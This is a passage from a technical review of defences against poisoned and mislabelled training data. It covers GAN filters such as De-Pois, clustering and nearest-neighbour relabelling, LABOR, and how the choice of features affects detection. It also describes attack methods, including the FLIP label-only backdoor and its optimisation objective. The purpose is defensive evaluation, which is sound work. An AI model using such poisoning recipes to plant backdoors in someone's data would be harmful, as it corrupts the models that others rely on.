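*De-Pois* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known GAN filter for poisoned training data. It is meant to be a single defence that works without knowledge of the type of attack or the model under attack. It starts from a small trusted set, by default 20% the size of the whole training set, and has three stages.

To enlarge the trusted set, a conditional GAN trains on the trusted examples and generates new ones, each for a requested class. A GAN trained on so little data tends to produce samples that are too similar or unconvincing, so Chen and colleagues add a third network, the "authenticator", which for image classification is an ordinary convolutional classifier. It predicts the class of each generated sample, and the cross-entropy between its prediction and the requested class becomes part of the GAN's training loss. The signs printed in the paper are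 presumably a mistake, because they would reward the generator for samples that the authenticator misclassifies. Training alternates between generating samples and updating the networks until the parameters stabilize.

The defender then combines the trusted examples with enough generated ones to match the size of the original training set. On CIFAR-10, the authenticator made the generated images much closer to real ones than those from a plain conditional GAN. The Fréchet inception distance, which is lower when two sets of images have more similar statistics, fell from 51.0 to 15.2. For real data it was 2.1.

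**Training the critic.** A second GAN trains on the enlarged set. This one is a conditional Wasserstein GAN with a gradient penalty, and its discriminator, called the critic, outputs a score that can be any number instead of a probability. The critic minimises

E_generated[D(x̃|y)] − E_real[D(x|y)] + λ E[(‖∇D(x̂|y)‖ − 1)²]

The first two terms push scores down for generated samples and up for "real" ones. Here, "real" samples are everything in the enlarged set, including the first GAN's output. The last term keeps the slope of the score close to 1 at points x̂ between real and generated samples, which limits how abruptly scores can change and makes training more stable. The critic takes five training steps for every step of its generator.

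Chen and colleagues call the finished critic a "mimic model" because it should behave like a target model trained on clean data. But the critic gives one score to each pair of sample and label, rather than predicting a class as a classifier does.

**Setting the cut-off.** The defender scores the whole enlarged set and computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the scores. The cut-off is μ − 1.96σ, and anything in the untrusted data with a lower score counts as poisoned. On CIFAR-10, μ was −0.5726 and σ was 0.2109:

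−0.5726 − 1.96 × 0.2109 ≈ −0.986

The paper reports a cutoff of −0.9859. If the scores of clean images follow a normal distribution, the filter would discard the roughly 2.5% that score below it. Chen and colleagues call this a 5% significance level, but a cutoff of 1.96 standard deviations gives 5% only when both tails count. A one-sided 5% cutoff would use 1.645 and fall at about −0.92.

The true share of discarded clean images may also be higher than 2.5%, since the mean and deviation come from samples that the critic trained on. Clean samples outside its training set could easily score a little lower.

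The critic's objective includes no real samples with wrong labels, which is the gap that Reed and colleagues found, so the critic is not directly trained to reject them. It can still give them low scores, because the label is one of its inputs and a sample paired with a wrong label may lie far from any pair in the enlarged set. Experiments are needed to show whether it does so reliably.

### What De-Pois detected

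Chen and colleagues tested label flipping only on Fourclass, which has 862 points, two features and, despite its name, two classes. No straight line separates the classes. They chose which labels to flip using an earlier method that favours points a classifier is confident about. Such flips are presumably among the easier ones for a label-aware detector to find.

Two of the other main attacks targeted CIFAR-10. One added faint changes to correctly labelled images so that the model would misclassify a particular image, and the other used poisoned samples generated by a GAN. The fourth attack manipulated the training data of a model that predicts house prices. The table gives the results with one poisoned sample for every five clean ones and a trusted set of 20%. The competing defences differ from row to row because Chen and colleagues compared De-Pois only with those suited to each attack.

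| Attack | Data | De-Pois accuracy | Best rival accuracy | De-Pois F1 | Best rival F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels | Fourclass | 0.929 | 0.840 | 0.954 | 0.911 |
| Altered images, correct labels | CIFAR-10 | 0.869 | 0.909 | 0.923 | 0.939 |
| Poison made by a GAN | CIFAR-10 | 0.783 | 0.636 | 0.703 | 0.718 |
| Manipulated regression data | House prices | 0.838 | 0.886 | 0.910 | 0.918 |

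De-Pois did best against flipped labels, where it beat all three methods it was compared with, including DUTI, which also uses trusted examples. In a further test on MNIST data poisoned by a gradient-based attack, its accuracy was on average 13% higher, and its F1 10% higher, than those of a defence that removes outlying points. The paper's abstract reports average accuracy and F1 above 0.9, but the four rows of the table average 0.855 for accuracy and 0.873 for F1.

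Chen and colleagues don't say whether "positive" means poisoned or clean in their recall and F1-scores. It probably means clean, which makes the scores less impressive than they look. For house prices, recall was 0.980 and F1 was 0.910, which implies a precision of about 0.85. The accuracy should then be 0.838 if "positive" means clean, exactly as reported, and about 0.97 if it means poisoned. The results for the first attack on CIFAR-10 also fit only if "positive" means clean, although the row for GAN-made poison fits neither meaning.

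On that reading, a filter that flags nothing would get an accuracy of 0.833 and an F1 of 0.909, because five sixths of the samples are clean. The house-price result is almost identical, and De-Pois would have caught only about 13% of the poison there. For the altered CIFAR-10 images, it would have caught about half.

The result for flipped labels is more convincing. The recall of 0.954 for clean points means that the filter wrongly rejected 4.6% of them, nearly twice the 2.5% that the cut-off implies. Combined with the accuracy of 0.929, this suggests that De-Pois caught roughly 80% of the flipped points and that a little under 80% of its flags were right. These are estimates from averages over five runs, and the published recall equals the published F1 at all six sizes of trusted set, so one may be a copy of the other. Even so, the detector clearly did better than guessing. The comparison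 with its rivals is less informative, because the best of them was barely better than flagging nothing.

A good result on Fourclass is also weak evidence that the method works on images. Fourclass has only two features, so a defender could plot the trusted points and see most of the wrong labels by eye. Chen and colleagues mention but didn't test the nearest-neighbour relabelling of Paudice and colleagues, which should suit such data well.

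### How much trusted data it takes

On Fourclass, reducing the trusted set from 30% to 20% of the training data barely changed accuracy against flips, which went from 0.931 to 0.929. With 5%, or about 30 of the roughly 600 training points, accuracy was 0.889. That is encouraging for a two-dimensional problem, but 30 examples would cover far less of the variety in a set of photos.

Accuracy and F1 fell quickly once the trusted share of the data dropped below 5%. Averaged over flipped labels, altered images and house prices, they went from about 90% with a 5% share to 70% with 0.5%, which for Fourclass is about three data points. Wrong labels in the trusted data also hurt performance, because the first GAN copies them. Mixing poison into the trusted data lowered accuracy and F1 by 10% on average, and they fell faster once more than 20% of that data was poisoned.

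The trusted set must also include every class, because the generator can't make examples of a class it has no examples of. In a test on CIFAR-10, De-Pois got worse as Chen and colleagues left more classes out of the trusted set. The task is also harder when the dataset has more classes. Against altered images, accuracy was 6% lower on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, than on CIFAR-10.

Training is slow too. On a consumer graphics card, the first GAN took 544 seconds for every 500 CIFAR-10 images it produced, and the critic took 654 seconds for every 500 images it trained on. If these times scale with the amount of data, preparing the filter for all 50,000 training images would take about 30 hours. Scoring 1,000 images afterwards took about a tenth of a second.

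All of these tests assume that the attacker does not know about the filter. In *Breaking the De-Pois Poisoning Defense*, Anani, Ghanem and Abdel Khaliq (2022) found that De-Pois failed on MNIST against an attacker who knew how it worked.

### One discriminator for each digit

Smutny (2025) tried a simpler design, training ten GANs on MNIST, each on 1,000 clean images of a single digit. To check an image labelled "4", the defender gives it to the discriminator for 4 and flags it if the score is too low. Changing the label sends the image to a different discriminator, so the score depends on the label even though no network receives the label as input.

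Smutny removed the final step that usually converts a discriminator's output into a probability. With that step, most images often got a score of about 0.99 whether or not their labels were correct, so a threshold could not separate correct labels from wrong ones.

He then gave each discriminator 500 images of its own digit and 4,500 images of the other nine, all labelled as its own digit. The discriminator for 0 separated the two groups clearly. The one for 5 was more typical, giving its own digit higher scores but with a less distinct gap. The discriminator for 4 failed on 1s and 9s, which tended to score higher than the 4s. Any threshold low enough to keep most of the 4s would also accept those mislabelled images.

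The training objective helps explain this failure. The discriminator for 4 was trained on real 4s and its generator's imitations of them, but never on a real 9. A 9 shares many strokes with a 4, and a clean 9 may look less like a bad imitation than some real 4s do. Marks and colleagues avoided part of this problem with their autoencoders by comparing the error for the assigned class with the errors for the other classes, whereas Smutny's method uses only one discriminator's score. Comparing scores across discriminators would be an obvious next step, though scores from separately trained GANs aren't on a common scale.

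Smutny reports the distributions of scores for wrong labels, but not recall or precision at a chosen threshold. His 100% detection rate comes from a different experiment, in which he altered the pixels of correctly labelled images. He set the threshold at the average score of clean images, which would reject about half of them if the scores are symmetrical. He considers false alarms a minor problem, since a person can review the flagged images. That may be true for a few important classes but not for a dataset with millions of examples.

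He recommends using the discriminators as a first layer alongside other detection methods. That seems right, because an attacker who knows which digits a discriminator confuses can flip the labels of those digits.

### GANs and ordinary classifiers

A defender with trusted data can check labels without a GAN by training an ordinary classifier on the trusted examples and flagging untrusted examples whose assigned label gets a low probability. De-Pois contains most of this alternative, since its authenticator is a classifier. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Smutny tested how well a classifier would have done by itself.

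A GAN might help when there is very little trusted data, by generating more examples for the detector to learn from. But all the information in those examples still comes from the trusted set and the design of the networks, so they are not guaranteed to work better than standard tricks such as shifting or cropping the real images. A GAN can also detect odd-looking features, which helps against altered or invented samples but not against flipped labels.

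Wang, Miller and Kesidis (2022), in *Anomaly Detection of Adversarial Examples using Class-conditional Generative Adversarial Networks*, made a relevant comparison, though not on flipped labels. They looked for images that an attacker had altered to fool a trained classifier. Their discriminator has two outputs, the probability D(x) that the image is real and a probability for each class, and the detector adds their logarithms:

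S = log D(x) + log p(c|x)

Here c is the class that the fooled classifier predicted, and a low S is suspicious. Wang and colleagues measured the area under the detection curve for false-alarm rates up to 20%. This area is 0.2 for a perfect detector and 0.02 for guessing. Against one strong attack on CIFAR-10, their method reached 0.188, compared with 0.058 for a GAN detector that was not tied to a class. Detectors built on the attacked classifier's features reached 0.053 to 0.159.

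Tying the GAN to a class helped a great deal, and here the GAN also beat detectors that used an ordinary classifier. But the attacker had designed the images to mislead that classifier, and this distorts the features those detectors rely on. Flipping a label doesn't change the image, so a classifier trained on trusted data would not have this problem.

If a defender used S to check assigned labels, flipping a label would change log p(c|x) but not D(x). The part of the discriminator that produces log p(c|x) is a classifier, so the label check would rely on ordinary classification, as it does in Razmi and Xiong's Classification Auto-Encoder.

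Thekumparampil, Khetan and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness of Conditional GANs to Noisy Labels*, trained GANs on randomly flipped labels, without trusted data. A standard conditional GAN reproduced the errors. With 20% of the MNIST labels flipped, only 76.5% of its generated digits matched the requested class. Shah and Ghosh (2026), in *Targeted Label-Flipping and Oversampling Attacks on Federated Conditional GANs*, flip labels deliberately to exploit the same weakness.

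Thekumparampil and colleagues fixed this by also flipping the labels of the generated images before passing them to the discriminator. If 20% of the real labels are wrong, 20% of the labels on generated images must be wrong too, or the discriminator can tell the two sets apart. The generator can match the real data only by producing the right digit before the flip. With this change, 99.4% of the generated digits matched the requested class. The first version must be given the rate at which each class is mislabeled as each other class, but a second version learns these rates during training and did about as well.

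They then used the generator to recover the true labels of training images. For an image x, the method searches for the random numbers z that make the generator's output for each class as close as possible to x, and picks the class with the closest match:

ŷ = argmin_y min_z ‖G(z, y) − x‖²

With 20% of the labels flipped, the second version recovered the wrong label for 8.6% of 500 images, compared with 13.8% for the standard conditional GAN. With 50% flipped, the error rates were 9.4% and 27.4%. Thekumparampil and colleagues also report that their method recovered labels better than a leading method at the time, a classifier whose loss corrects for the flips.

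That is the best evidence for GANs here, but another of their results weakens it. Even with no flipped labels, recovering labels through the generator gave the wrong answer for 6.9% of the images, while the ordinary convolutional classifier they trained on clean MNIST labels to grade the generated digits was 99.2% accurate.

In the earlier example of 50,000 training images with 1,500 flipped labels, a checker that disagrees with 6.9% of the correct labels would raise about 3,350 false alarms, so its precision couldn't exceed 31% even if it caught every flip. With an error rate of 0.8%, it would raise about 390 false alarms, and its maximum precision would be 79%. The two error rates don't come from a direct comparison on the same images, but the gap is too large to be explained by a sample size of 500.

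Searching through the generator also takes a lot of computation. Wang and colleagues needed around 300 steps per search on MNIST, and checking a label requires a search for every class, whereas a classifier needs only one pass. On CIFAR-10, their generator-based detector did no better than guessing in most tests, because the generator couldn't reproduce even clean images well. Thekumparampil and colleagues tested label recovery only on MNIST. When they trained on CIFAR-10 with no flipped labels, a separate classifier assigned only 75% of the generated images to the requested class. A detector trained on a dataset enlarged with such images could learn new label errors from them.

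*GANs for learning from very high class conditional noisy labels* (2020) found that the goal of generating good images can conflict with the goal of labelling them correctly, since a GAN that is good at generating samples may not be good at generating correctly labelled ones.

Other methods find wrong labels without a GAN or trusted examples from the suspect dataset. *Learning from Training Dynamics* (2022) trains an ordinary classifier on the suspect data and records how its predictions change during training. A second network, which learned from CIFAR images with artificially corrupted labels, uses this record to predict which labels are wrong. The second network worked on five other image datasets without retraining.

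Newer GAN defences don't yet provide strong evidence for using GANs against flipped labels. *PUREVQ-GAN* (2025) passes each training image through a network that rebuilds it from a limited set of learned pieces, which removes faint malicious changes to the pixels but would leave a flipped label unchanged. *Counter-adversarial training data distribution validation* (2026) is closer to a method for checking labels. It trains the generator of a conditional GAN to produce samples that avoid detection and do as much damage as possible to a classifier trained on them. The discriminator therefore learns from examples of harmful poison, unlike De-Pois's critic.

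## How does clustering find wrong labels?

Clustering groups samples without using their labels, so flipping a label never moves a sample to another group. A defender can then flag any label that differs from most labels in its group. The resulting score is label-aware because this comparison uses the labels.

### The majority-label rule

Suppose k-means puts 200 images of handwritten digits into one group, with 170 labelled "0" and 30 labelled "4". The defender takes the group to be zeros and flags the 30 images labelled "4". Whether that is right depends on what the images show, and the same label counts fit at least three situations:

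| What the 200 images show | What the attacker did | Flips caught | Good images lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 zeros | Relabelled 30 zeros as "4" | 30 of 30 | 0 of 170 |
| 170 zeros and 30 fours | Nothing | None to catch | 30 of 200 |
| 200 fours | Relabelled 170 fours as "0" | 0 of 170 | 30 of 30 |

The rule works perfectly on the 200 zeros. When the group contains two classes, it removes every four. When the attacker flipped more than half of the group's labels, it removes all the correct labels and keeps all the false ones, which is worse than doing nothing.

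Using more, smaller groups helps with mixed classes because each group is more likely to contain only one class. But an attacker needs fewer flipped labels to make up the majority of a small group. If an attacker flips 1,500 labels in a training set of 50,000 images, they cannot reach a majority in any of ten equal groups, because that would take more than 2,500 flips. With 1,000 groups of 50 images, a majority takes only 26 flips, so the attacker could reach one in 57 groups by choosing images that end up in the same groups. Flipping 3% of the labels at random would almost never produce a majority in any group.

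The attacker also has to use the same false label throughout. If 110 of 200 zeros get new labels spread evenly over the other nine digits, each false label has only about 12 images, and "0" is still the most common label with 90.

Thebaud, Joshi and colleagues (2023) tested the majority-label rule on one-second recordings of spoken commands in *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks*. In their backdoor attack, the attacker added a quiet clap to 10% of the recordings in a class of miscellaneous words and relabelled those recordings "left". The defender trained a network without labels to turn each of the 85,511 recordings into a list of numbers, then sorted these lists into 1,000 groups.

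The filter removed 99.57% of the poisoned recordings and 7.42% of the good ones. A second round of clustering, on features adjusted to separate the classes better, reduced the share of good recordings removed to 5.50%. The backdoor's success rate fell from 99.75% to 0.25%. Because good recordings far outnumbered the 5,407 poisoned ones, precision was still only about 55%. The filter also removed 5.45% of the data when there was no attack, so most of the loss of good recordings seems to come from imperfect grouping.

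Thebaud and colleagues could reduce the loss to 0.26% by removing samples only from the class with the most flags. This failed when the poisoned recordings came from a small class, because there were so few of them that the filter picked the wrong class and removed none of them.

When the clap was five times its original volume, the filter caught only 0.02% of the poisoned recordings, or about one of them. The clap probably drowned out the words, so the poisoned recordings formed their own groups, in which "left" was the majority label. An attacker who only flips labels can't add a sound, and would have to find recordings that already sound alike to get the same effect.

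### Nearest neighbours

A simpler method compares each sample with its nearest neighbours instead of forming clusters. Dey and Islam trace the idea to "edited nearest neighbours", an older way of cleaning data. In the version by Paudice and colleagues, the defender finds the most common label among each training sample's k nearest neighbours, where k is a chosen number. If the share of neighbours with that label is at least η, a threshold set between 0.5 and 1, the defender gives the sample that label. Otherwise the sample keeps its own label.

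With k = 10 and η = 0.6, an image's label changes from "4" to "0" if seven of its ten neighbours are labelled "0". If η were 0.8, the image would keep its label.

Using more neighbours (a larger k) gives more protection against heavy poisoning. Suppose all the neighbours truly belong to one class and an attacker has flipped 20% of the labels at random. A single neighbour has the wrong label 20% of the time, the majority of five neighbours is wrong about 5.8% of the time, and the majority of 11 is wrong about 1.2% of the time. But in a small dataset, the eleventh neighbour may belong to another class. This fits the experiments, where larger values of k did better with many flips and smaller ones did slightly better with few or none.

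Paudice and colleagues tested the rule against their own greedy label-flipping attack on the cancer, digit and spam data. They set η to 0.5 and chose k using their trusted examples. Flipping 20% of the training labels raised the classifier's error several-fold. Relabelling brought the error back close to the clean level on the cancer and spam data, and to very slightly above it on the digits. Without an attack, relabelling made the classifier slightly worse, presumably because it changed some correct labels, though the paper doesn't report how many.

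These tests used an attack that the defence is well suited to detect. Flipping labels far from the boundary between two classes tends to do the most damage, but it also leaves the flipped samples surrounded by samples that all have the other label. Paudice and colleagues left attackers who try to avoid detection to future work.

Müller, Roschmann and Böttinger (2021), in *Defending Against Adversarial Denial-of-Service Data Poisoning Attacks*, measured the drawbacks of the neighbour rule. They used k = 10 and η = 0.6 on seven small datasets with 10% poison, and removed suspicious samples instead of relabelling them. Their attack went beyond label flipping, because after changing each poisoned sample's label it also shifted the features to do more harm.

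The neighbour rule's reported averages are 0.031 for false positives and 0.018 for false negatives. Both figures must be shares of the whole dataset, because removing a random tenth of the data scores 0.09 on each. Since about a tenth of the samples were poisoned, the rule wrongly removed about 3.4% of the good samples and missed about 18% of the poisoned ones. The classifier-based method that Müller and colleagues propose wrongly removed 1.8% and missed 22%.

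The neighbour rule is simple and takes little compute, so a more elaborate clustering method should have to outperform it. *SEI-SHIELD* (2026), a method for recognising individual radio transmitters by their signals, still uses the rule to filter out wrong labels, checking how well each label agrees with those of its neighbours.

### Clustering the codes within each class

A defender can also sort samples by their assigned label first, then look for two groups within each class. If someone has relabelled photos of dogs as cats, the "cat" class will contain photos of both animals. Mehlman and colleagues took this approach in *Detecting Poisoning Attacks against Speech Datasets using Variational Autoencoders*.

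They trained a variational autoencoder on the suspect recordings without labels and took the latent code of each recording. Within each class, they reduced the codes to 24 numbers and used k-means to split them into two groups, V₁ and V₂. They then fitted a multidimensional bell curve to each group (P₁ and P₂) and measured how badly each curve fits the other group's codes:

L = ½ × [average of −log P₁(v) over V₂ + average of −log P₂(v) over V₁]

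A high L means the two groups are very different. In one dimension, if both curves have a standard deviation of 1 and their centres are a distance d apart, L is about 1.42 + d²/2. Moving the centres from 2 apart to 4 apart raises L from about 3.4 to 9.4.

K-means splits even a clean class in two, so the defender compares L across classes and looks for a class whose L stands out. Someone then checks by hand which of that class's two groups contains the poisoned examples.

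Mehlman and colleagues tested this only on backdoors. In the main experiment, the attacker added a clap to 10% of the recordings in a mixed "other" class and labeled them as one command. That command's L was almost twice as high as those of the clean classes, and the two groups matched the good and poisoned recordings with 99.5% accuracy. The defender therefore can't lose much more than 0.5% of the good recordings in the attacked class, and loses none from the other classes if only that class stands out. After filtering, the backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to 5%, and accuracy on ordinary recordings rose from 89% to 91%.

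They then reused the same autoencoder on 220 attacks, which used a clap or a whistle and covered all pairs of source and target classes. The AUROC for telling attacked classes from clean ones was about 0.96. The method usually failed when the attacker added recordings with a clap to the "other" class, which is already a mixture of many words. It also failed to find the attacked class when the attacker poisoned only 1% of the source class.

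It's hard to know how much of this success would carry over to plain flips. The poisoned recordings shared a sound that the clean ones didn't have, which probably made them easier to separate. The autoencoder had trained on data containing claps and did somewhat worse on whistles, which suggests that the trigger mattered. With plain flips, only the spoken word would set the two groups apart. If an attacker flipped labels at random across all classes, each class would receive a few samples from every other class. These samples might not form a second group, and no class would stand out.

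### Relabelling Android malware

Taheri, Javidan and colleagues (2019) tested plain label flips in *On Defending Against Label Flipping Attacks on Malware Detection Systems*. They described each Android app by a list of yes-or-no features, such as whether it requests a given permission, and labelled it as malware or benign.

Their attacker also uses clustering. The attack splits the apps into two groups with k-means and gives each app a silhouette value:

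s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the app's average distance to the other apps in its own group, and b is its average distance to the apps in the other group. The value is near 1 for an app that fits its group well and negative for one that would fit better in the other group. The attacker flips the label of every app whose value is zero or less, so the flipped apps lie where the groups overlap.

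The defence needs trusted data, and 20% of each dataset served this purpose. A neural network trains on the trusted apps and predicts a label for every app in the training set. The defender then computes four measures of how well two groupings of the same apps agree:

- The Rand index is the share of all pairs of apps that the two groupings treat alike, either putting both apps together or keeping them apart.
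- Mutual information measures how much an app's place in one grouping reveals about its place in the other.
- Homogeneity is 1 when every cluster contains only one class, and lower when classes are mixed.
- The Fowlkes–Mallows index also counts pairs, but ignores those that both groupings keep apart. It is high when most pairs that are together in one grouping are also together in the other.

The defender adds one training app at a time to the trusted set, recomputes the four measures and sums their changes. If the total is within 0.1 of zero, the defender accepts the app as correctly labelled.

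With all features included, the malware classifier's average accuracy on three collections of apps was about 95%, 97.6% and 98.5% after this defence, compared with about 80%, 79% and 77% after the neighbour rule of Paudice and colleagues. The difference was especially large for one type of feature, the messages that parts of an app use to communicate. On the Drebin collection, the attack made the classifier miss 49% of malware. The neighbour rule reduced this to 39%, and this defence reduced it to 2%.

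The neighbour rule probably did badly because the flipped apps were in the overlap between two groups. An app there has neighbours of both kinds, so their majority label is a poor guide to its correct label. By contrast, in the attack tested by Paudice and colleagues, the most damaging flips were far from the boundary.

The new defence's results may not come from its four cluster measures. Adding one app to n others can change the Rand index by at most 2/(n + 1). The Contagio collection has 28,760 apps, so its trusted set would have about 5,750, and adding one app would change the index by less than 0.0004. The other three measures would also change very little. As the procedure is written, a cut-off of 0.1 would accept almost every app.

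If so, most of the correction must come from the neural network trained on trusted labels. Taheri and colleagues don't report how well that network did without the cluster measures, or how many correct labels the defence changed. Their false-positive rates instead count benign apps that the final classifier labelled as malware.

### Asking a person to name the groups

When most samples in a group have false labels, the majority-label rule gives the group the wrong name. LABOR, the method in *Just a little human intelligence feedback!* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2025), avoids this by having a person name the groups. It sorts the training data into as many groups as there are classes. The person then inspects 5 to 20 samples from each group and names the group after the class that most of them belong to.

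Naming the groups takes little work. If 80% of a group belongs to one class, the majority class among 15 randomly chosen samples will be the right name 99.6% of the time. For ten classes, that means looking at 150 samples.

LABOR also trains an ordinary classifier on the suspect labels and removes every sample whose predicted label differs from the name of its group. The person's check solves the problem of a flipped majority, but a good sample that lands in the wrong group may still be removed.

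Luo and colleagues tested LABOR only on backdoors in which the attacker added a trigger and changed the label. They report how many samples LABOR removed. Subtracting the number of poisoned samples from that total gives the minimum number of good samples removed. The actual number was higher if LABOR missed any poisoned samples.

| Data | Poisoned | Removed | Good samples lost (at least) | Samples in the wrong group |
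|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photos | 500 | 5,253 | 9.6% | 17.5% |
| MNIST digits | 600 | 6,128 | 9.3% | 17.5% |
| ImageNet photos, 200 classes | 10,000 | 28,579 | 20.6% | 30.0% |
| Spoken digits | 1,000 | 1,473 | 4.6% | 14.1% |
| Film reviews | 250 | 576 | 1.3% | 13.6% |

Losing nearly a tenth of the good CIFAR-10 photos did little harm to the final model. Its accuracy went from 93.0% to 92.7%, while the backdoor's success rate fell from 99.7% to 11.7%. Losing a fifth of the good ImageNet photos lowered accuracy by about 1.4 points.

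LABOR removed fewer examples than expected from the quality of the grouping. If 13.6% of the 25,000 film reviews were in the wrong group, about 3,400 should have disagreed with a classifier that had learned its training labels well, but LABOR removed only 576. Perhaps the classifier made many of the same mistakes as the clustering, but Luo and colleagues don't explain the gap. In another CIFAR-10 test, the attacker poisoned 5,000 photos and LABOR removed 4,732, so at least 268 poisoned photos remained.

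LABOR compares each group's name with the classifier's prediction. To work reliably on plain flips, it would need a small change, comparing the name with the assigned label instead. In a backdoor attack, the classifier learns to connect the trigger with the false label, so its prediction for a poisoned sample differs from the group's name. A flipped sample has no trigger, so unless the classifier has memorised the false label, it may well predict the true class. That prediction matches the group's name, and LABOR will keep the sample.

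A trigger can corrupt the clustering. The loud clap is one example, and *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (2026) describes other attacks on models that learn from unlabelled data. Luo and colleagues argue that a trigger can't do this because it works only through its connection with a label. Their argument does hold for plain flips, which leave the features unchanged.

### Arbitrary cut-offs and distances in high dimensions

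Müller and colleagues object that, when clustering and outlier detection are used as defences, the cut-offs are often arbitrary and distances become less useful as the number of features grows.

Clustering methods depend on settings that the defender must choose. The neighbour rule needs a cut-off, η, the malware defence uses a cut-off of 0.1, and the majority-label rule depends on the number of groups. A defender can tune these settings with trusted data but has to guess without it. Scores based on counting neighbours are also coarse. Dey and Islam note that with 20 neighbours, there are only 21 possible scores. In one of their tests, 396 of 50,000 images tied for the most suspicious score, so a defender who could remove only 200 would have had no basis for choosing among them.

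A defender can derive the cut-off from the data, as Razmi and Xiong did with a Gaussian mixture. Müller and colleagues instead train a classifier on the suspect data and sort the samples by the probability it gives their assigned labels. They remove every sample below the point where this probability rises most steeply, then repeat the process. Because there is always a steepest point, the method discarded an average of 1.9% of the samples even when none were poisoned.

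The objection about distances has a mathematical basis. The squared distance between two samples is a sum with one term for each feature. If the features are independent, its average grows in proportion to the number of features, d, but its standard deviation grows only in proportion to √d. For features spread evenly between 0 and 1, the standard deviation is about 118%/√d of the average, which is 84% with two features but only about 4% with 784, the number of pixels in an MNIST image. With 784 such features, nearly all samples, including nearest neighbours, would be about equally far apart.

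Real pixels are far from independent, though. Neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, and images of trousers resemble each other in many pixels at once. The results of Müller and colleagues don't fit their objection well. The neighbour rule made no mistakes separating trousers from sneakers in images of 784 pixels. It did worst on spam, with only 57 features, where it lost about 11% of the good emails and missed half of the poison.

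One reply to the objection is to cluster compressed codes instead of raw features, as Mehlman and colleagues did. By the same formula, 24 independent numbers would give a spread of about 24%, making near and far samples easier to tell apart. But the codes also have to preserve the differences between classes. When Mehlman and colleagues compressed the raw audio features with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data varies most, the resulting clusters matched the good and poisoned recordings no better than chance. The choice of features can matter more than the clustering rule. Dey and Islam ran the same neighbour test on the same flipped labels, and its AUROC was 0.546 with one set of features and 0.967 with another.

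## Does it matter which features the detector reads?

The choice of features matters a great deal for tests that compare an example's label with the labels of similar examples. These tests measure similarity using a list of numbers for each example, usually taken from the second-to-last layer of a trained classifier. If the classifier was trained on flipped labels, those labels have influenced its features. As the network learns to fit a dog photo labelled "cat", the photo's features become more like those of cat photos. By the end of training, the photo may sit among real cats, whose labels match its false one.

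Autoencoders avoid this problem because they train without labels. So do self-supervised encoders, which are trained, for example, to produce similar features for two crops of the same photo. Razmi and Xiong's Classification Auto-Encoder is an exception because it learns its latent code together with a classifier trained on the suspect labels.

### A backdoor made only of flipped labels

Dey and Islam measured the difference using FLIP, an attack by Jha and colleagues that plants a backdoor without altering any training images. The attacker first trains an "expert" model on data with an ordinary backdoor, in which some trucks carry a trigger pattern and the label "deer", and saves its weights along the way. The attacker then looks for labels that would push a model along the same path when it trains on clean images. From saved weights θₖ, one training step on the backdoored data leads to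 θₖ₊₁, and one step on the clean images with the new labels leads to φₖ₊₁. The attack adjusts the labels to reduce

‖θₖ₊₁ − φₖ₊₁‖² / ‖θₖ₊₁ − θₖ‖²

At this stage, each label is a set of class probabilities. In the last step, the attacker picks the images where the probability of a wrong class exceeds that of the correct class by the most, and relabels them as that wrong class.

Dey and Islam used FLIP to choose their 1,500 label flips in CIFAR-10. In the truck-to-deer attack, the resulting model classified 99.7% of trucks with the trigger as deer, while its accuracy on ordinary images fell only from 92.6% to 89.5%. In the dog-to-cat attack, 1,416 of the flipped images were dogs, and all but one of the new labels were "cat". About 28% of the dogs in the training set were therefore relabeled as cats.

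### The same tests on four sets of features

Two of the four feature sets came from copies of ResNet-32, a standard image classifier, one trained on the flipped labels and one on the correct labels. The other two came from a small and a large version of DINOv2, a public self-supervised encoder, which Dey and Islam used without further training.

Their neighbour test scores image i by the share of its k nearest neighbours that have a different label:

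d(i) = (1/k) × (number of neighbours j with ỹⱼ ≠ ỹᵢ)

Here ỹ is the assigned label, which may be false, and k is 20. If 17 of an image's 20 neighbours have a different label, its score is 0.85.

The class-centre test compares the image with the average of each class:

p(i) = max over c of ⟨fᵢ, μ_c⟩ − ⟨fᵢ, μ_ỹᵢ⟩

In this formula, fᵢ is the image's feature list, μ_c is the average feature list of the images labelled c (the centre of that class), and the brackets stand for similarity. A truck labelled "deer" might have a similarity of 0.80 to the truck centre and 0.35 to the deer centre, for a score of 0.45. With its correct label it would score 0. Images with flipped labels shift the centres, so the preferred version drops the 20% of each class farthest from its centre and then recomputes the centre.

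The table gives each test's average precision, which is the precision averaged over all levels of recall. Random guessing would score about 0.03, the share of flipped labels.

| Features | Neighbours, truck to deer | Neighbours, dog to cat | Class centres, truck to deer | Class centres, dog to cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on flipped labels | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| Small DINOv2 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
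| Large DINOv2 | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| Classifier trained on correct labels | 0.97 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On dogs and cats, the neighbour test had an AUROC of 0.546 with features trained on flipped labels, 0.967 with features from the small DINOv2, and 0.995 with features trained on correct labels. A real defender wouldn't have the last set of features, because training them requires the correct labels. But the result shows that a classifier's features can be excellent for detecting flipped labels, and that fitting the flipped labels ruins them.

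A model trained on wrong labels can still help find them, though, as the audit in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* showed for random and human errors. FLIP's flips may be harder to find because so many of them make the same change, such as labelling similar dogs as cats. A network can learn that change as a rule, whereas it has to memorise scattered errors one by one.

Changing the features also doesn't help tests that ignore labels within a class. Activation clustering splits each class into two groups and treats the smaller one as suspicious. Inside the "cat" class, its AUROC was 0.903 on the features trained on flipped labels but 0.122 on DINOv2's. An AUROC that far below 0.5 suggests that most of the flipped dogs ended up together in the larger group. The two groups held 47.7% and 52.3% of the class, so size was a bad way to choose between them.

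### What the defences cost

Jha and colleagues tried three defences against FLIP and found that one, SPECTRE, worked well. SPECTRE uses the features of a model trained on the suspect data and searches each class for examples whose features deviate in an unusual direction. It requires a rough estimate of how many examples to remove. Dey and Islam set it to remove 20% of every class, reproduced its published success on trucks and deer, and compared it with the class-centre test on small-DINOv2 features. Each time, they retrained the classifier on the remaining images, and they averaged the results over three runs.

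| Attack and defence | Images deleted | Accuracy on ordinary images | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
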